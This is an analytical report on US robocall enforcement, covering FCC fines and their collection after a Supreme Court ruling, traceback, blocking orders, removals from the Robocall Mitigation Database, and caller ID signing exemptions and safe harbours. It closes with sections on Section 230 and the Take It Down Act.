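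Companies also have reasons to pay. A jury trial is expensive and public. The FCC can't use the unpaid fine against a company, but it can reconsider the conduct behind it when the company next needs something from the agency, as long as the company has a chance to dispute the facts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) argues that the agency keeps considerable leverage because its long investigations can make settlement attractive. This leverage matters much less to a company that can close and reopen under another name than to one that expects to deal with the FCC for decades.

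The ruling probably changes little for illegal robocallers, who weren't paying their fines anyway. Operators that used to pay have the most reason to reconsider. The four big mobile carriers of the time, AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint, paid fines totalling about $196 million in the location cases before they went to court. A carrier facing a fine for false attestation or a false database filing now knows that it can hold off paying until a trial, which may never happen.

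The ruling also makes each case harder for the government. The FCC must act on most violations within a year, though it has longer for spoofing and intentional illegal robocalls. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) predicts that the agency will face more pressure to use that year to build cases the Justice Department can later prove from scratch. The longer periods apply mainly to what callers do, so a carrier that breaks the signing rules may benefit from the one-year limit.

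### The bill that would let the FCC sue

The U.S. Senate's *FCC Legal Enforcement Act* (2025), introduced by Ben Ray Luján, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, would let the FCC sue in its own name if the Justice Department had not done so within 120 days of a referral. The FCC would have to give priority to unpaid fines above $25 million. If the bill had been law, the FCC could have gone to court in the Rising Eagle case in October 2023.

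Experts had told lawmakers that little fine money came in because of delays at the Justice Department, and the previous FCC chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, had repeatedly asked Congress for the power the bill would grant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Luján Bill Would Let FCC Collect Robocall Fines*. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described letting agencies sue for themselves as an option for Congress.

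The bill would remove one of several obstacles. The FCC would still have to persuade a jury and then find assets. The bill also covers only fines for violating section 227, which mostly restricts callers. The duty to sign calls comes from a different section, so the FCC would still depend on the Justice Department to collect a fine from a carrier that signed calls falsely. This is the larger gap for changing what operators do. Giving priority to fines above $25 million is also a problem, because the biggest fines tend to punish the biggest campaigns, whose organisers may have hidden their money by the time a case reaches court. The $6 million fine on Kramer and the $9.9 million fine on Rhodes would both be below that threshold.

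### Suits by the FTC, the states and the people called

The FTC has done better at collecting money, with nearly $400 million from violators since the Do Not Call Registry began, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). That is more than three times the 2019 figure, though the two totals may not count the same things. The FTC can negotiate a settlement that a court then enforces, as it did with Globex Telecom, so it avoids orders that defendants may lawfully ignore. It has also pursued more of the supply chain, including VoIP providers, dialling platforms and makers of soundboard software, which lets a caller play recorded phrases during a conversation. The agency credits this work for keeping robocall complaints below their 2017 peak, though complaint counts are a weak measure of its effect.

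State attorneys general have a different advantage because their cases can end in a ban that a judge enforces. Eight states pursued Spiller in a Texas federal court case that began in 2020. In March 2023 they won judgments that shut down several of his companies and barred him from robocalls and telemarketing. He carried on through new telecommunications companies and false names, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Wins Judgment Forcing Robocaller Out of Telecommunications Business* (2025). The court found him in contempt in October 2024 and later ordered him to pay the states $601,763 for the cost of the contempt case, as Communications Daily's *Federal Judge Robocaller Must Pay More Than 600000 to 8 States* (2025) reported.

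That award is about 0.3% of the FCC's fine, or less than 0.06 cents for each of the billion calls in the FCC's case. It covers lawyers' fees and costs and is not meant to recover his profit. But it is a court order, so he risks further contempt penalties if he ignores it, whereas ignoring the FCC's $225 million order carries no penalty.

People who receive illegal robocalls can also sue under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which allows them to claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Rising Eagle made at least 86.9 million robocalls to mobile phones, so its theoretical liability at the lower rate was more than $43 billion. That figure is meaningless in practice, because a person who received a spoofed call usually can't tell whom to sue, and a lawyer has little reason to take a case against a company without assets. Private suits are therefore likely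 to fall mainly on identifiable businesses with assets, including some that made careless mistakes with consent. They are also a poor way to reach operators, because the Act mainly targets callers rather than the companies that carry their calls.

Settlements are for smaller sums than fines, but defendants agree to them. Health Advisors, one of Rising Eagle's clients, settled with Missouri's attorney general for $8,500. Rising Eagle cited this settlement as proof that its own fine was unjust. The FCC replied that Missouri had acted under a different statute and at a different stage of the process. That is a fair point, but it does little to explain why Health Advisors, which sold the insurance, received such a small penalty.

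### Who pays and who disappears

The parties that pay have something the government can act against, such as a network, a large customer base or business that depends on the FCC. AT&T and Verizon paid before any court had ruled on an appeal. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that signed the calls using a cloned Biden voice, settled within three months of the FCC proposing a fine, while Kramer, who arranged the calls, did not pay his. The finding that the government collected nothing in 2024 does not count Lingo's settlement, because it covers only violations of section 227 and the FCC had accused Lingo of breaking the signing rules.

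The parties that don't pay tend to be individuals and small companies, some of them foreign. According to In Compliance Magazine's account of the *Journal*'s report, both agencies blamed small operations that can close or change identity when an investigation threatens them, and operators abroad whose assets are hard to seize. The FCC's list of referrals fits this description. Three of the ten cases involve companies with names like JSquared Telecom, Virtual Telecom and OnTel, so those who disappear include operators as well as callers.

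Fines therefore have the most effect on the companies that earn least from bad traffic. A large carrier with little interest in six-second calls will pay a fine or spend money to avoid one, but a small VoIP firm that depends on such calls may have no money to collect. Raising the amount does little to change this. If the FCC could detect and collect its proposed $1,000 fine for an improper attestation on one six-second call in a million, the fine would cancel out the revenue. That is an enormous penalty for a solvent carrier, but the FCC may collect nothing from a company with rented servers and a virtual office.

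Spiller belongs to both groups because he ran phone companies as well as calling campaigns. Neither the FCC's fine nor the 2023 ban on robocalls and telemarketing stopped him. In May 2025 the court barred him from starting any other telecommunications company, from working with certain people who had helped him, and from using aliases in government filings.

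## Cutting an operator off from the network

A phone company with rented servers and no assets can ignore a fine, but it has no service to sell if other phone companies refuse its calls. The FCC can order them to refuse. The order takes effect without a trial and does not depend on collecting money, whereas an FCC fine is not binding until a court orders payment.

The FCC cuts providers off in two ways. A blocking order requires other companies to stop accepting calls from a named provider that has failed to deal with illegal traffic. Removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database has a similar effect, because companies may accept calls directly only from providers listed there. The evidence for either step often comes from traceback.

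### Traceback

The Industry Traceback Group, which USTelecom runs, starts with the terminating provider and asks which company handed over the call. It then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the originating provider or can trace the call no further. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company on the route, according to the FCC's report to Congress. Providers have had to answer promptly since May 2021 and within 24 hours since January 2024, so tracing a call through five companies can still take five days.

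Law enforcement agencies, phone companies and call-blocking firms suggest calls to trace. YouMail, for example, passes on voicemails its users have flagged. A bank or shop whose name callers are misusing can also ask for a traceback, sometimes for a fee. The group takes a case only if the source is credible, the calls appear fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case justifies the effort.

USTelecom reported a total of more than 25,000 tracebacks by mid-2025, according to Mintz (2025). In 2024 the group began 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls, 131 fewer than the year before. Over the same period, the number of live calls it traced, many of them apparently spoofed, rose from 607 to 1,408.

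In 69% of the tracebacks completed in 2024, the originating provider warned the caller or ended its service, down from 84% the year before. The FCC doesn't report warnings and terminations separately. A caller who gets a warning may keep calling, and one who loses service can sign up with another provider, so the 69% probably overstates how often tracebacks stopped the caller.

The FCC gives no overall response rate in its report. A rate would be useful because one company that doesn't respond can end a traceback, although its silence then becomes evidence against it. The report has a spreadsheet of the providers that declined requests, including some that answered other requests in the same year. The FCC also publishes the figures late. Its report on 2024 came out on 23 December 2025, and its *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026)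 set a deadline of 1 May 2026 for data on 2025.

### Blocking orders

The FCC's Enforcement Bureau has to go through three steps before other companies must block a provider's calls:

1. The bureau sends a notification of suspected illegal traffic, which typically cites tracebacks. The provider must promptly investigate and report how it stopped the calls, or explain why they were legal.
2. If the provider doesn't do this, or lets similar calls through, the bureau may issue an initial determination order, which gives it a last chance to comply.
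3. If the provider still fails, the bureau may issue a final determination order. Companies that take calls directly from the provider must refuse them from 30 days after the order's release.

A notification can be enough to get a company with an established business to act. Lingo Telecom received one in February 2024 over the calls that cloned Biden's voice, and settled with the FCC that August. Veriwave Telco, the apparent source of robocalls about a "National Tax Relief Program", did not answer its notification of April 2024, and the bureau issued an initial order 95 days later.

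Two cases in 2026 ended with the FCC cutting the operator off. Belthrough had originated some robocalls impersonating internet service providers and brought others in from abroad. The FCC (2026) notified it in September 2025, issued an initial order in February, and cut it off on 12 March. Belthrough had acknowledged the notification but done nothing else. SK Teleco had originated calls impersonating Walmart. It had promised in its database filing to answer every traceback request within 24 hours, but the FCC (2026) found that it had answered none about those calls and cut it off in June.

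Companies directly connected to Belthrough had to block its calls within 48 hours. Those connected to SK Teleco had 30 days, though they could choose to start within 48 hours. The difference matters because robocallers can place calls quickly. At the rate Rising Eagle placed its billion health insurance calls in 2019, a robocaller could place more than 230 million in 30 days.

### Removal from the database

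Every provider in the database must certify, under penalty of perjury, that it will answer traceback requests within 24 hours. If a company ignores several requests, the FCC treats its filing as deficient and can remove the company from the database without proving that any particular call was illegal. The FCC has to prove much more in a suit over a fine.

The FCC (2026) set out the procedure in an order to nine companies on 27 August. It begins with a notice that explains the fault. If the company doesn't correct it, the bureau issues a public order giving the company 14 days to do so or to explain why it should stay in the database. If that fails too, the bureau removes the company's filing. Other companies must then refuse all calls directly from that company, except calls to 911 and calls from emergency services and government emergency numbers. The company can't file again unless both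 the Enforcement Bureau and the Wireline Competition Bureau agree.

The FCC used this power sparingly at first. It began with orders to seven providers, according to Cloud Communications' *FCC Enforcement Bureau Orders 7 Providers to Show Cause*, and in 2024 it removed twelve companies in one order and one in another. Its December 2024 order went to 2,411 providers. On 6 August 2025 the FCC removed 185 of them that tracebacks had identified as the source of a suspect call, its gateway into the country, or a company that had not replied. Later that month the FCC announced that it had removed more than 1,200 others.

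The grounds for the mass removal were mostly clerical. The FCC (2025) said the companies had not supplied information due by 26 February 2024, and their plans for preventing robocalls were missing or incomplete. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency had removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, so the two orders of August 2025 account for nearly all of them.

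Many of those companies may have been carrying few calls or none. The FCC picked out about one in seven of the companies removed in August because of their traceback history. Most of the removed companies had apparently never joined the signing system. The mass removal cleaned up the register, but it is weak evidence that the FCC cut off much illegal traffic.

### How long a removal takes

| Company or group | First notice or order | Cut off | Days |
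|---|---|---|---|
| Ananya Traders | 9 September 2025 | By 6 October 2025 | At most 27 |
| 14 companies with incomplete filings | 24 March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 162 |
| Belthrough | 10 September 2025 | 12 March 2026 | 183 |
| SK Teleco | 2 December 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 192 |
| 185 companies with a traceback history | 10 December 2024 | 6 August 2025 | 239 |
| 8 companies that ignored tracebacks | 29 September 2025 | 13 November 2026 | 410 |

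The counts for the 14 and the 185 companies start from a public order, so they exclude any earlier notice. The 14 were among 35 companies that the FCC had told to correct their filings (FCC, 2026). The longest wait in the table is about a quarter of the time the FCC took, after the calls stopped, to refer Rising Eagle's unpaid fine to the Justice Department.

The eight companies cut off in November 2026 waited the longest, although their cases were the clearest. The traceback group had reported them in July 2025 for not replying. The FCC sent the notices that September, issued the public order 332 days later and removed the companies 78 days after that. Other phone companies then had two days to block their calls. Collection 3, the ninth company in the order, was not among those removed.

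Legal safeguards account for only 28 of the 410 days, since each company had 14 days to respond to the notice and 14 more to respond to the order. Ananya Traders had two weeks to respond, and TLP's *FCC Removes Ananya Traders LLC and Other Companies from RMD* (2025) reported its removal within another two weeks.

Two consumer groups, EPIC and NCLC (2022), asked for the automatic removal of providers that failed to respond to tracebacks or repeatedly appeared in them. The case for automatic removal is good when a provider doesn't respond, because replying is entirely within its control. The case is weaker for repeated appearances, since a large wholesaler will appear in many tracebacks just because it carries a lot of calls.

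### How few companies carry most of the bad calls

ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. The database held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, and 45 is about 0.4% of that number. If the pattern holds for illegal calls in general, the FCC could achieve far more by acting quickly against a few dozen companies than by checking thousands of filings.

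The traceback figures also show concentration, though much less of it. The group identified 714 American and foreign providers in its 2024 tracebacks, the equivalent of about 6% of the database. That total may include companies that only passed a call along, and it counts a provider that appeared once the same as one that appeared a hundred times.

How the FCC should treat the 25 carriers depends on their place in the route. If they are originating providers, cutting them off would stop most of the calls until the callers found new companies. If they are intermediate carriers, cutting them off would also block a great many lawful calls, and the illegal ones might take another route. Commsrisk criticised a ZipDX presentation to FCC lawyers for blaming intermediate carriers, which in its view distracts from the lack of punishment for the callers. Even if the 25 are intermediate carriers, the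 concentration of calls among so few would be useful, because the FCC can supervise 25 carriers much more closely than 11,000, and each could refuse the customers that send it the worst traffic.

### Coming back under another name

The bar on filing again applies only to the company, so the people behind it can register a new one. When the FCC proposed changes in July 2026, it named bad actors' ability to "enter (or re-enter)" the database as a problem. Of the 714 providers in the 2024 tracebacks, 275 had never appeared in a traceback before. Some must be honest newcomers or companies that had escaped notice, but removed operators returning under new names would also produce a steady supply of new providers.

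Three of the nine companies in the August 2026 order, Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream, registered on the same day in April 2024 and have consecutive registration numbers. That could be a coincidence, or one person could have filed all three registrations. If one person did, removing only one of the companies could have left that person with the other two.

The FCC has tried naming the people as well as the companies. In May 2024 it classified a network it called Royal Tiger, with members in the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and India, as a threat to consumers. Its companies had carried calls impersonating government agencies, banks and utilities. The classification helps other phone companies recognise the people involved, but it doesn't itself require anyone to block their calls.

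A removed provider can also evade the ban by sending its calls through another company. Companies must refuse calls that come directly from a removed provider, but if one registered company breaks this rule, the next company in the route may accept the calls in good faith because they come from a registered company. A traceback could expose the arrangement, but only after the calls had gone through.

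### Filings that nobody checked

A register can keep out bad actors only if someone checks its entries. In November 2024, the attorneys general of 46 states and the District of Columbia complained to the FCC about "clearly false" information in its Robocall Mitigation Database, according to Communications Daily's *47 State AGs, Others Urge FCC Action on Improving Robocall Mitigation Database* (2024). They cited false or incomplete contact details, blank or irrelevant robocall plans, and statements that conflicted with the companies' other FCC filings, according to State AG Report's *Bipartisan AG Coalition Urges the FCC to Close Robocall Loophole*. They also said registration had not kept bad actors out, according to Mondaq's *Large Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Submits Comment*.

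The FCC has mostly removed operators for the easier of these faults to find, such as a blank plan or a missing field. Discovering that a well-written plan is fictitious takes an investigation. SK Teleco's filing contained the right promise, and the FCC learned only from the tracebacks that it was worthless.

### Innocent customers and fair warning

Removal blocks lawful calls along with illegal ones. Emergency calls are exempt, but a clinic that buys its service from a removed company may find that its appointment reminders no longer go through. It may have only two days to find another provider, and the FCC's procedure doesn't require anyone to warn it. The damage is small if the company served mostly robocallers, but it would be much greater for a local phone company with ordinary subscribers. Some of the first seven targets may have been companies of that kind, judging by names such as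 Sharon Telephone Company.

The threat is hardly credible against a large carrier, because cutting one off would disconnect millions of people. Fines therefore work better against national carriers, which can pay them, and removal works better against small VoIP firms, which are easy to cut off and may never pay a fine. Both penalties are hardest to use against a medium-sized wholesaler that carries a mixture of good and bad traffic.

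A bureau chief can sign a removal order without a hearing before a judge, so the advance warning to the company is very important. For the companies in the August 2026 order, the bureau emailed its first notices to the contact named in each filing. A company that gave a false address is at fault if it misses the email, but a small company that carelessly let its contact details lapse could also miss it, and would then have only the public order and its 14 days.

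The FCC first cited national security as a ground for removal in orders to three companies, which had also failed to update their filings. It still had to give them notice and a chance to correct the faults, as Mondaq's *FCC First National Security Cited for Removal from Robocall Mitigation Database* explained.

### Cutting off access to phone numbers

The FCC can also restrict who gets phone numbers, which matters more as robocallers switch from spoofed numbers to genuine ones. In December 2025 it asked for comments on limiting access for companies on its Covered List of equipment and services that it considers a national security risk. It also asked how to take back numbers from VoIP companies that lose their authorisation. Eleven months later, on 19 November 2026, it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to American numbers. Phillips reported that the aim was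 to prevent scam robocalls and Chinese cyber espionage.

This is milder than removal from the database, since a company without its own numbers can still carry other companies' calls. It may also be able to get numbers from a company with direct access, unless the new rule prevents that.

### The July 2026 proposal on the database

The July proposal addresses several of these weaknesses. Its rules would apply to existing filings as well as new ones, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). The agency asked for comments on vetting companies before they enter the database, finding and removing bad actors already in it, keeping removed companies from returning, and audits. It also considered the filing duties of related companies and the use of outside firms to file, which are both relevant to cases like the three consecutive registrations.

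The FCC is also worried that some companies provide voice service without thinking of themselves as voice service providers. It wants to make clear that the duty to register doesn't depend on what a company calls its service or what technology it uses, and that a company can be a provider even if it never deals directly with callers.

The FCC also asked about resources for running the database. Resources may matter as much as any new rule, because the eight companies that ignored tracebacks stayed connected for more than a year, even though the procedure for cutting them off required only four weeks' notice.

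When the FCC consulted on robocall filings in 2024, much of the industry already accepted that the filings needed to improve. According to EPIC's *Reply Comments*, CTIA and USTelecom, which represent mobile and other phone companies, filed joint comments with three public interest groups and shared their aim of protecting consumers from illegal calls. Communications Daily's *Groups Welcome Proposed Modifications to FCC Robocall Mitigation Database* (2024) reported support for "swift enforcement", a faster way to suspend deficient filings, and a filing fee.

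The disagreements were about the burden on companies and the proof they should provide. NTCA, which represents rural carriers, called the rules "in some cases confusing and vague" and opposed charging companies another fee to correct a clerical error. ZipDX wanted registrants to submit documents showing that they had reported their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. This would address the problem of new names more directly than another certification would, because a person can register many companies but has only one identity. It would still miss someone who used a relative or a paid stand-in. The attorneys general made further suggestions in November 2026, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

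### The proposals on customers and upstream providers

The other 2026 proposals would make phone companies refuse bad customers before the FCC has to act. Originating providers must already know their customers, but the rule lets them decide how. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on requiring them to collect identifying information from new and renewing customers, verify it, keep it, and check it again later.

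The existing duty towards upstream providers, the companies that hand over calls, asks only for "reasonable and effective steps" against large volumes of illegal traffic. Under the May 2026 proposal, every company would have to:

- obtain detailed information directly from each upstream provider and verify it;
- check that the provider complies with certain FCC rules and has a compliant filing in the database;
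- monitor the traffic it receives;
- refuse or end service if the provider is, or is likely to be, the source of illegal calls.

The last duty would matter most, because it would let a company cut off a bad provider in days without waiting for a notice, an order and a removal. Several other companies would also judge a filing that the FCC had never checked. But the provider would lose the safeguards of the FCC's procedure. A wholesaler that also sells directly to callers might, out of self-interest, decide that a competing reseller was "likely" to be a source of illegal calls. Wholesalers would be at least as likely to make the opposite error and keep a bad provider connected, because the provider is a customer whose traffic earns them money.

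The FCC also proposed a larger role for STI-GA in overseeing providers, though the VON Coalition objected to giving it enforcement work. Joshua Bercu, who heads the traceback group, told Congress that the FCC's existing power to remove companies and block their traffic gives the system "real teeth" (Bercu, 2025). Two months later, the FCC began its mass removals.

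## Safe harbours and exemptions

A safe harbour shields an operator from liability if it takes a stated precaution against abuse. An exemption lifts or postpones a duty, usually because the operator has no practical way to comply yet. The FCC has used both in its robocall rules. Call blocking is the best test of whether a safe harbour changes what operators do, because some carriers were blocking calls before they had one.

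### Blocking before the protection arrived

A carrier that blocked a lawful call by mistake could breach its duty to complete calls. As of June 2019, phone companies offered blocking software only to customers who asked for it, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *FCC Cracks Down on Robocalls* (2019). The FCC had repeatedly said that these services were lawful, but carriers were still unsure when they could use them. To resolve this, the FCC (2019) ruled that month that carriers could block unwanted calls by default if customers could opt out.

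About a month later, AT&T (2019) announced automatic fraud blocking for millions of lines and credited the ruling. It was the only large carrier to do so at first. CBS News (2019) reported that T-Mobile and Verizon customers still had to switch blocking on, and that Sprint charged $2.99 a month for a caller ID service that could flag likely spam.

The ruling made default blocking clearly lawful, but carriers were still liable for blocking the wrong calls. They gained protection from that liability a year later.

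### The blocking safe harbours

The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2020), adopted in July and in effect from 14 October, created two safe harbours from liability under the Communications Act and the FCC's rules for failing to complete a call. Neither covers claims under other laws, such as breach of contract.

One safe harbour protects a terminating provider that blocks calls using "reasonable analytics", meaning software that judges calls by their patterns. The provider must let customers opt out, may not add a charge to the bill, and must run a contact point where callers can dispute a block for free.

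The other safe harbour protects a company that refuses all traffic from a bad provider. The FCC must first have notified that provider of illegal calls on its network, and the provider must have failed either to curb them within 48 hours or to keep illegal callers from signing up. Before blocking, the company must send the FCC a summary of its reasons.

A further FCC order, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (December 2020), extended the analytics protection to network-wide blocking, with no opt-out, of calls "highly likely to be illegal". A person must oversee the system, and the provider must investigate a suspicious pattern before blocking, perhaps by ringing the displayed number, reading complaints or asking the originating provider. If one number produces both A-level calls that look lawful and C-level calls that look illegal, the provider may block only the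 C-level ones.

### Whether carriers changed what they did

Most of the visible change came before the legal protection. An FCC report from June 2020, described in Commsrisk's *Plenty of Call Blocking Apps, but Few Inter-Telco Calls Authenticated by STIR/SHAKEN*, found that carriers were already blocking billions of calls automatically and that all the larger ones offered customers blocking tools. AT&T had been blocking suspicious calls on its wholesale network for several years before the December order protected the practice.

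Complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls fell from 232,000 in 2018 to 193,000 in 2019 and 154,000 in 2020. Most of that decline also came before October 2020, though the FCC warned that the pandemic had reduced complaints for several months.

The FCC argued that carriers needed protection because fear of liability had held some of them back. A news release quoted by ACA International called this "a concern that kept some companies from implementing robust robocall blocking efforts". That may well be true of smaller carriers, which have less money for lawyers. Later evidence is thin. In an FCC report covered by the Hutch Post (2021), carriers said they were blocking more calls than ever with few mistakes, but the coverage gave no counts.

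Some carriers may have started blocking earlier because they expected the safe harbour, which the FCC proposed in June 2019 and Congress ordered that December. That can't explain AT&T's wholesale blocking, which began before the proposal. The clear 2019 ruling probably did more to encourage blocking than the 2020 immunity, at least among large carriers. Immunity matters little to a company that makes few mistakes, and AT&T told the FCC that fewer than ten complaints about its wholesale blocking had required any remedy.

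That figure was also the FCC's main answer to critics, including INCOMPAS, the communications company Twilio, credit unions, survey researchers and alarm companies, who worried that carriers would block lawful calls. The FCC found AT&T's low number of complaints persuasive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because callers can't complain about a block they don't know about. Partly for this reason, the same order required carriers to send blocked callers an immediate electronic notice.

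Threatening providers with blocking got faster results than permitting other carriers to block them. In April and May 2020 the FCC and the FTC warned six gateway providers carrying pandemic scams from abroad that the FCC would let other companies refuse all their calls. Within 48 hours, all six said they had stopped the traffic. The July safe harbour made this a standing procedure, but a carrier that used it had to turn away a paying customer. Blocking is now compulsory after a final order.

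### Reliance on signatures

In the TRACED Act, Congress told the FCC to protect carriers that block calls by mistake while relying on caller ID authentication. The FCC made use of that authentication a condition of the analytics safe harbour. To qualify, a terminating provider must have deployed call signing in its own network, accept other companies' signatures, and use them in its blocking software wherever available.

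The condition was meant to reward companies for adopting signing, but large providers had to sign calls by 30 June 2021 anyway, so the reward could have hurried them for less than nine months. Small providers had longer, but those with entirely non-internet networks couldn't verify signatures and so couldn't claim the protection. The trade association ITTA asked for protection that didn't depend on signing. The FCC replied that such carriers could go on blocking calls under the 2019 ruling, which left them to do so at their own risk.

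The FCC did avoid one loophole by letting qualifying providers block unsigned calls as well as signed ones. It reasoned that protecting only the blocking of signed calls "could encourage bad actors" to send theirs over older networks. It also refused a request from the Professional Association for Customer Engagement to forbid the blocking of any call with an A-level attestation. That was the right decision, since many of those attestations later turned out to be false.

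Mislabelled calls get less attention than wrongly blocked ones. In July 2020 the FCC asked whether the safe harbour should also cover a carrier that misjudges how far to trust a call, and that December it declined to create redress rules for labels. A clinic whose calls are labelled "scam likely" therefore has weaker rights than one whose calls are blocked, although patients may miss the calls either way.

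### Callers who check for reassigned numbers

Phone companies reassign disconnected numbers, so a pharmacy with a customer's consent may robocall a stranger, who can sue under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The FCC once let callers make one call to a reassigned number without liability, but a federal appeals court struck that rule down in 2018. Later that year the FCC ordered the creation of a national database of disconnected numbers, which opened in November 2021.

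A caller pays to submit a number and the date of consent, and the database reports whether the number has been permanently disconnected since. If it wrongly returns "no", the caller is not liable for the resulting call. The protection covers only the database's errors. It is useful to banks, pharmacies and debt collectors, whose contacts may have changed numbers since consenting to calls, but not to fraudsters, who never had consent.

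It is hard to judge how much the safe harbour changed calling habits, because the risk of lawsuits already gave businesses good reason not to call strangers. But callers can easily prove that they checked a number, since a log records whether and when they did so.

### Who doesn't have to sign calls

The FCC decides whether a hardship is "undue" by weighing the burdens and barriers that providers face against the public benefit of prompt signing. Two of the exemptions below are based on the technology rather than on hardship.

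| Exempt providers or calls | Basis | Reason | Proposal of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small providers | Hardship | Cost was high for their revenue, and few vendors served them | None, since the exemption has ended |
| Providers that can't get a signing token | Hardship | Industry rules shut them out | Repeal |
| Small providers of satellite calls using North American numbers | Hardship | Few users, and calls too costly for robocallers | Ask whether to repeal |
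| Providers without control of their network | Technical | No equipment on which to install signing | Keep, and write into the rules |
| Non-internet parts of a network | Technical, set by Congress | Signatures can't travel there | None, as a separate proposal covers it |

The FCC justified the delay for small providers by citing their costs and their small share of subscribers, which it said would limit the harm. But subscriber numbers are a poor guide to robocalls, since one customer can place millions. In 2021 the FCC found that some of these providers were indeed likely sources of illegal robocalls. By then, products for signing calls had also become easier to buy.

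In return for the delay, exempt providers had to run a robocall mitigation programme and describe it in the Robocall Mitigation Database. This condition was reasonable in principle, but it achieved little while the FCC left the plans unchecked. The FCC now also requires plans from providers that sign their calls, so having one is no longer an extra obligation for exempt providers.

### Whether bad traffic moved to exempt carriers

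The FCC's 2021 finding about small providers suggests that illegal calls are concentrated where calls aren't signed. Tracebacks also suggest this, since in about a third of them the originating provider hadn't signed the call, which the FCC thinks may reflect an effort to hide the source.

INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance quoted TransNexus's unconfirmed suspicion that some providers were deliberately using non-internet links "to launder their identity" from calls they had signed.

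None of this evidence shows that any caller moved from a signing carrier to an exempt one. Robocallers used small VoIP firms long before signing existed, so the exemptions may have protected their existing suppliers without attracting new callers to them. The share of calls that arrived signed rose from 24% in October 2022 to 38.8% in October 2025, while the exemption for older networks stayed in place.

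The exemption for satellite calls has no end date, so anyone trying to evade the rules could have tried to claim it, but FCC staff found only four database filings that did so in late 2025. The Satellite Industry Association told the agency that satellite service doesn't suit large numbers of short calls, and nobody contradicted it. An exemption seems to attract abuse only when the exempt service is cheap enough to abuse.

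### The 2026 plan to repeal the hardship extensions

On 29 April 2026 the FCC published a draft of *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), which proposed repealing both remaining hardship extensions, the token extension and the satellite extension. On 13 May the Satellite Industry Association asked the agency to remove or revise the satellite proposal. The version the commissioners adopted a week later proposes repealing only the token extension and asks for comments on the satellite extension.

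The FCC correctly identified the flaw in the satellite exemption. Low call volumes and a clean record suggest that an exemption would do little harm, but they don't show that signing calls would be a hardship. Providers had claimed the exemption in nine filings by early 2026, so it matters little for now, though the FCC pointed to the growth of satellite services.

Repealing the token extension may change less than it appears to. Staff found 338 filings that claimed it, 3.2% of the database. In 272 of them, the company said it lacked control of its network, which is covered by a separate exemption that would remain. Nine came from relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities, which the FCC is considering separately. Repeal would therefore affect the other 57 companies most, because staff thought their explanations were inadequate.

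Some of those companies had a weak case. They wrote that they lacked a company code or hadn't filed a form that the token requires, but didn't explain what prevented them from getting or filing it. ZipDX told the FCC that a genuine phone company could do both fairly easily, though INCOMPAS had argued in 2023 that some business models made the code hard to get.

The network-control exemption matters more, because it covers resellers. In October 2025 the FCC asked whether to repeal it, but by May 2026 it had concluded that it couldn't, because a company with no internet-protocol equipment for its calls has no way to sign them. Instead it proposed to define control as operating equipment that the company owns or leases. The test would apply to each call, so a company could be exempt for some calls and not others. A wholesaler couldn't pass its signing duty to a reseller by giving it a software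 login.

### Protection without conditions: Section 230

Online platforms have had a much broader protection since 1996. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. A separate clause protects the good-faith removal of objectionable material. The main protection has no expiry date and does not require services to take precautions, so it isn't a safe harbour in the sense used for phone companies. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that it applies even after a victim has notified the service of a harmful post.

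Matthew Herrick's suit against the dating app Grindr shows how Section 230 can block claims over impersonation. Herrick alleged that a former boyfriend had created fake profiles of him on the app, that more than a thousand men had turned up at his home and workplace as a result, and that the company had ignored repeated complaints. He argued that the app was defectively designed because it lacked basic protections against impersonation. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his suit in 2019, mainly because of Section 230. Another appeals court was more open to design claims in 2021, when it let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed.

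Supporters of Section 230 argue that without it platforms would delete anything doubtful or stop moderating at all, and that small services couldn't afford the lawsuits. These worries are serious, particularly for speech that someone powerful wants removed. Critics reply that if a company isn't liable even after being told about abuse, it has little financial reason to fix the feature that enables it. Cases like Herrick's support the critics, since he was asking for a change to the product and had told the company why.

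Whether Section 230 covers generative AI is unsettled. The law protects a service only for information that another party provides, and it counts anyone who helps create the content, even in part, as a provider of it. A company whose model produces a cloned voice looks more like a contributor than a host. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said that it shouldn't protect such output. A platform that hosts a clip someone made elsewhere has a much stronger claim to protection.

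### Good-faith removal under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, after a valid request. It also protects platforms from claims over material they remove in good faith when the facts made unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later proves lawful.

The Take It Down Act's safe harbour works like the phone companies' protection for mistaken blocking, since it lowers the risk of acting too readily. But the phone rules require companies to provide a contact point, respond to disputes and stop blocking once a caller shows a mistake. The Act gives people whose lawful images are removed no comparable way to get them restored.

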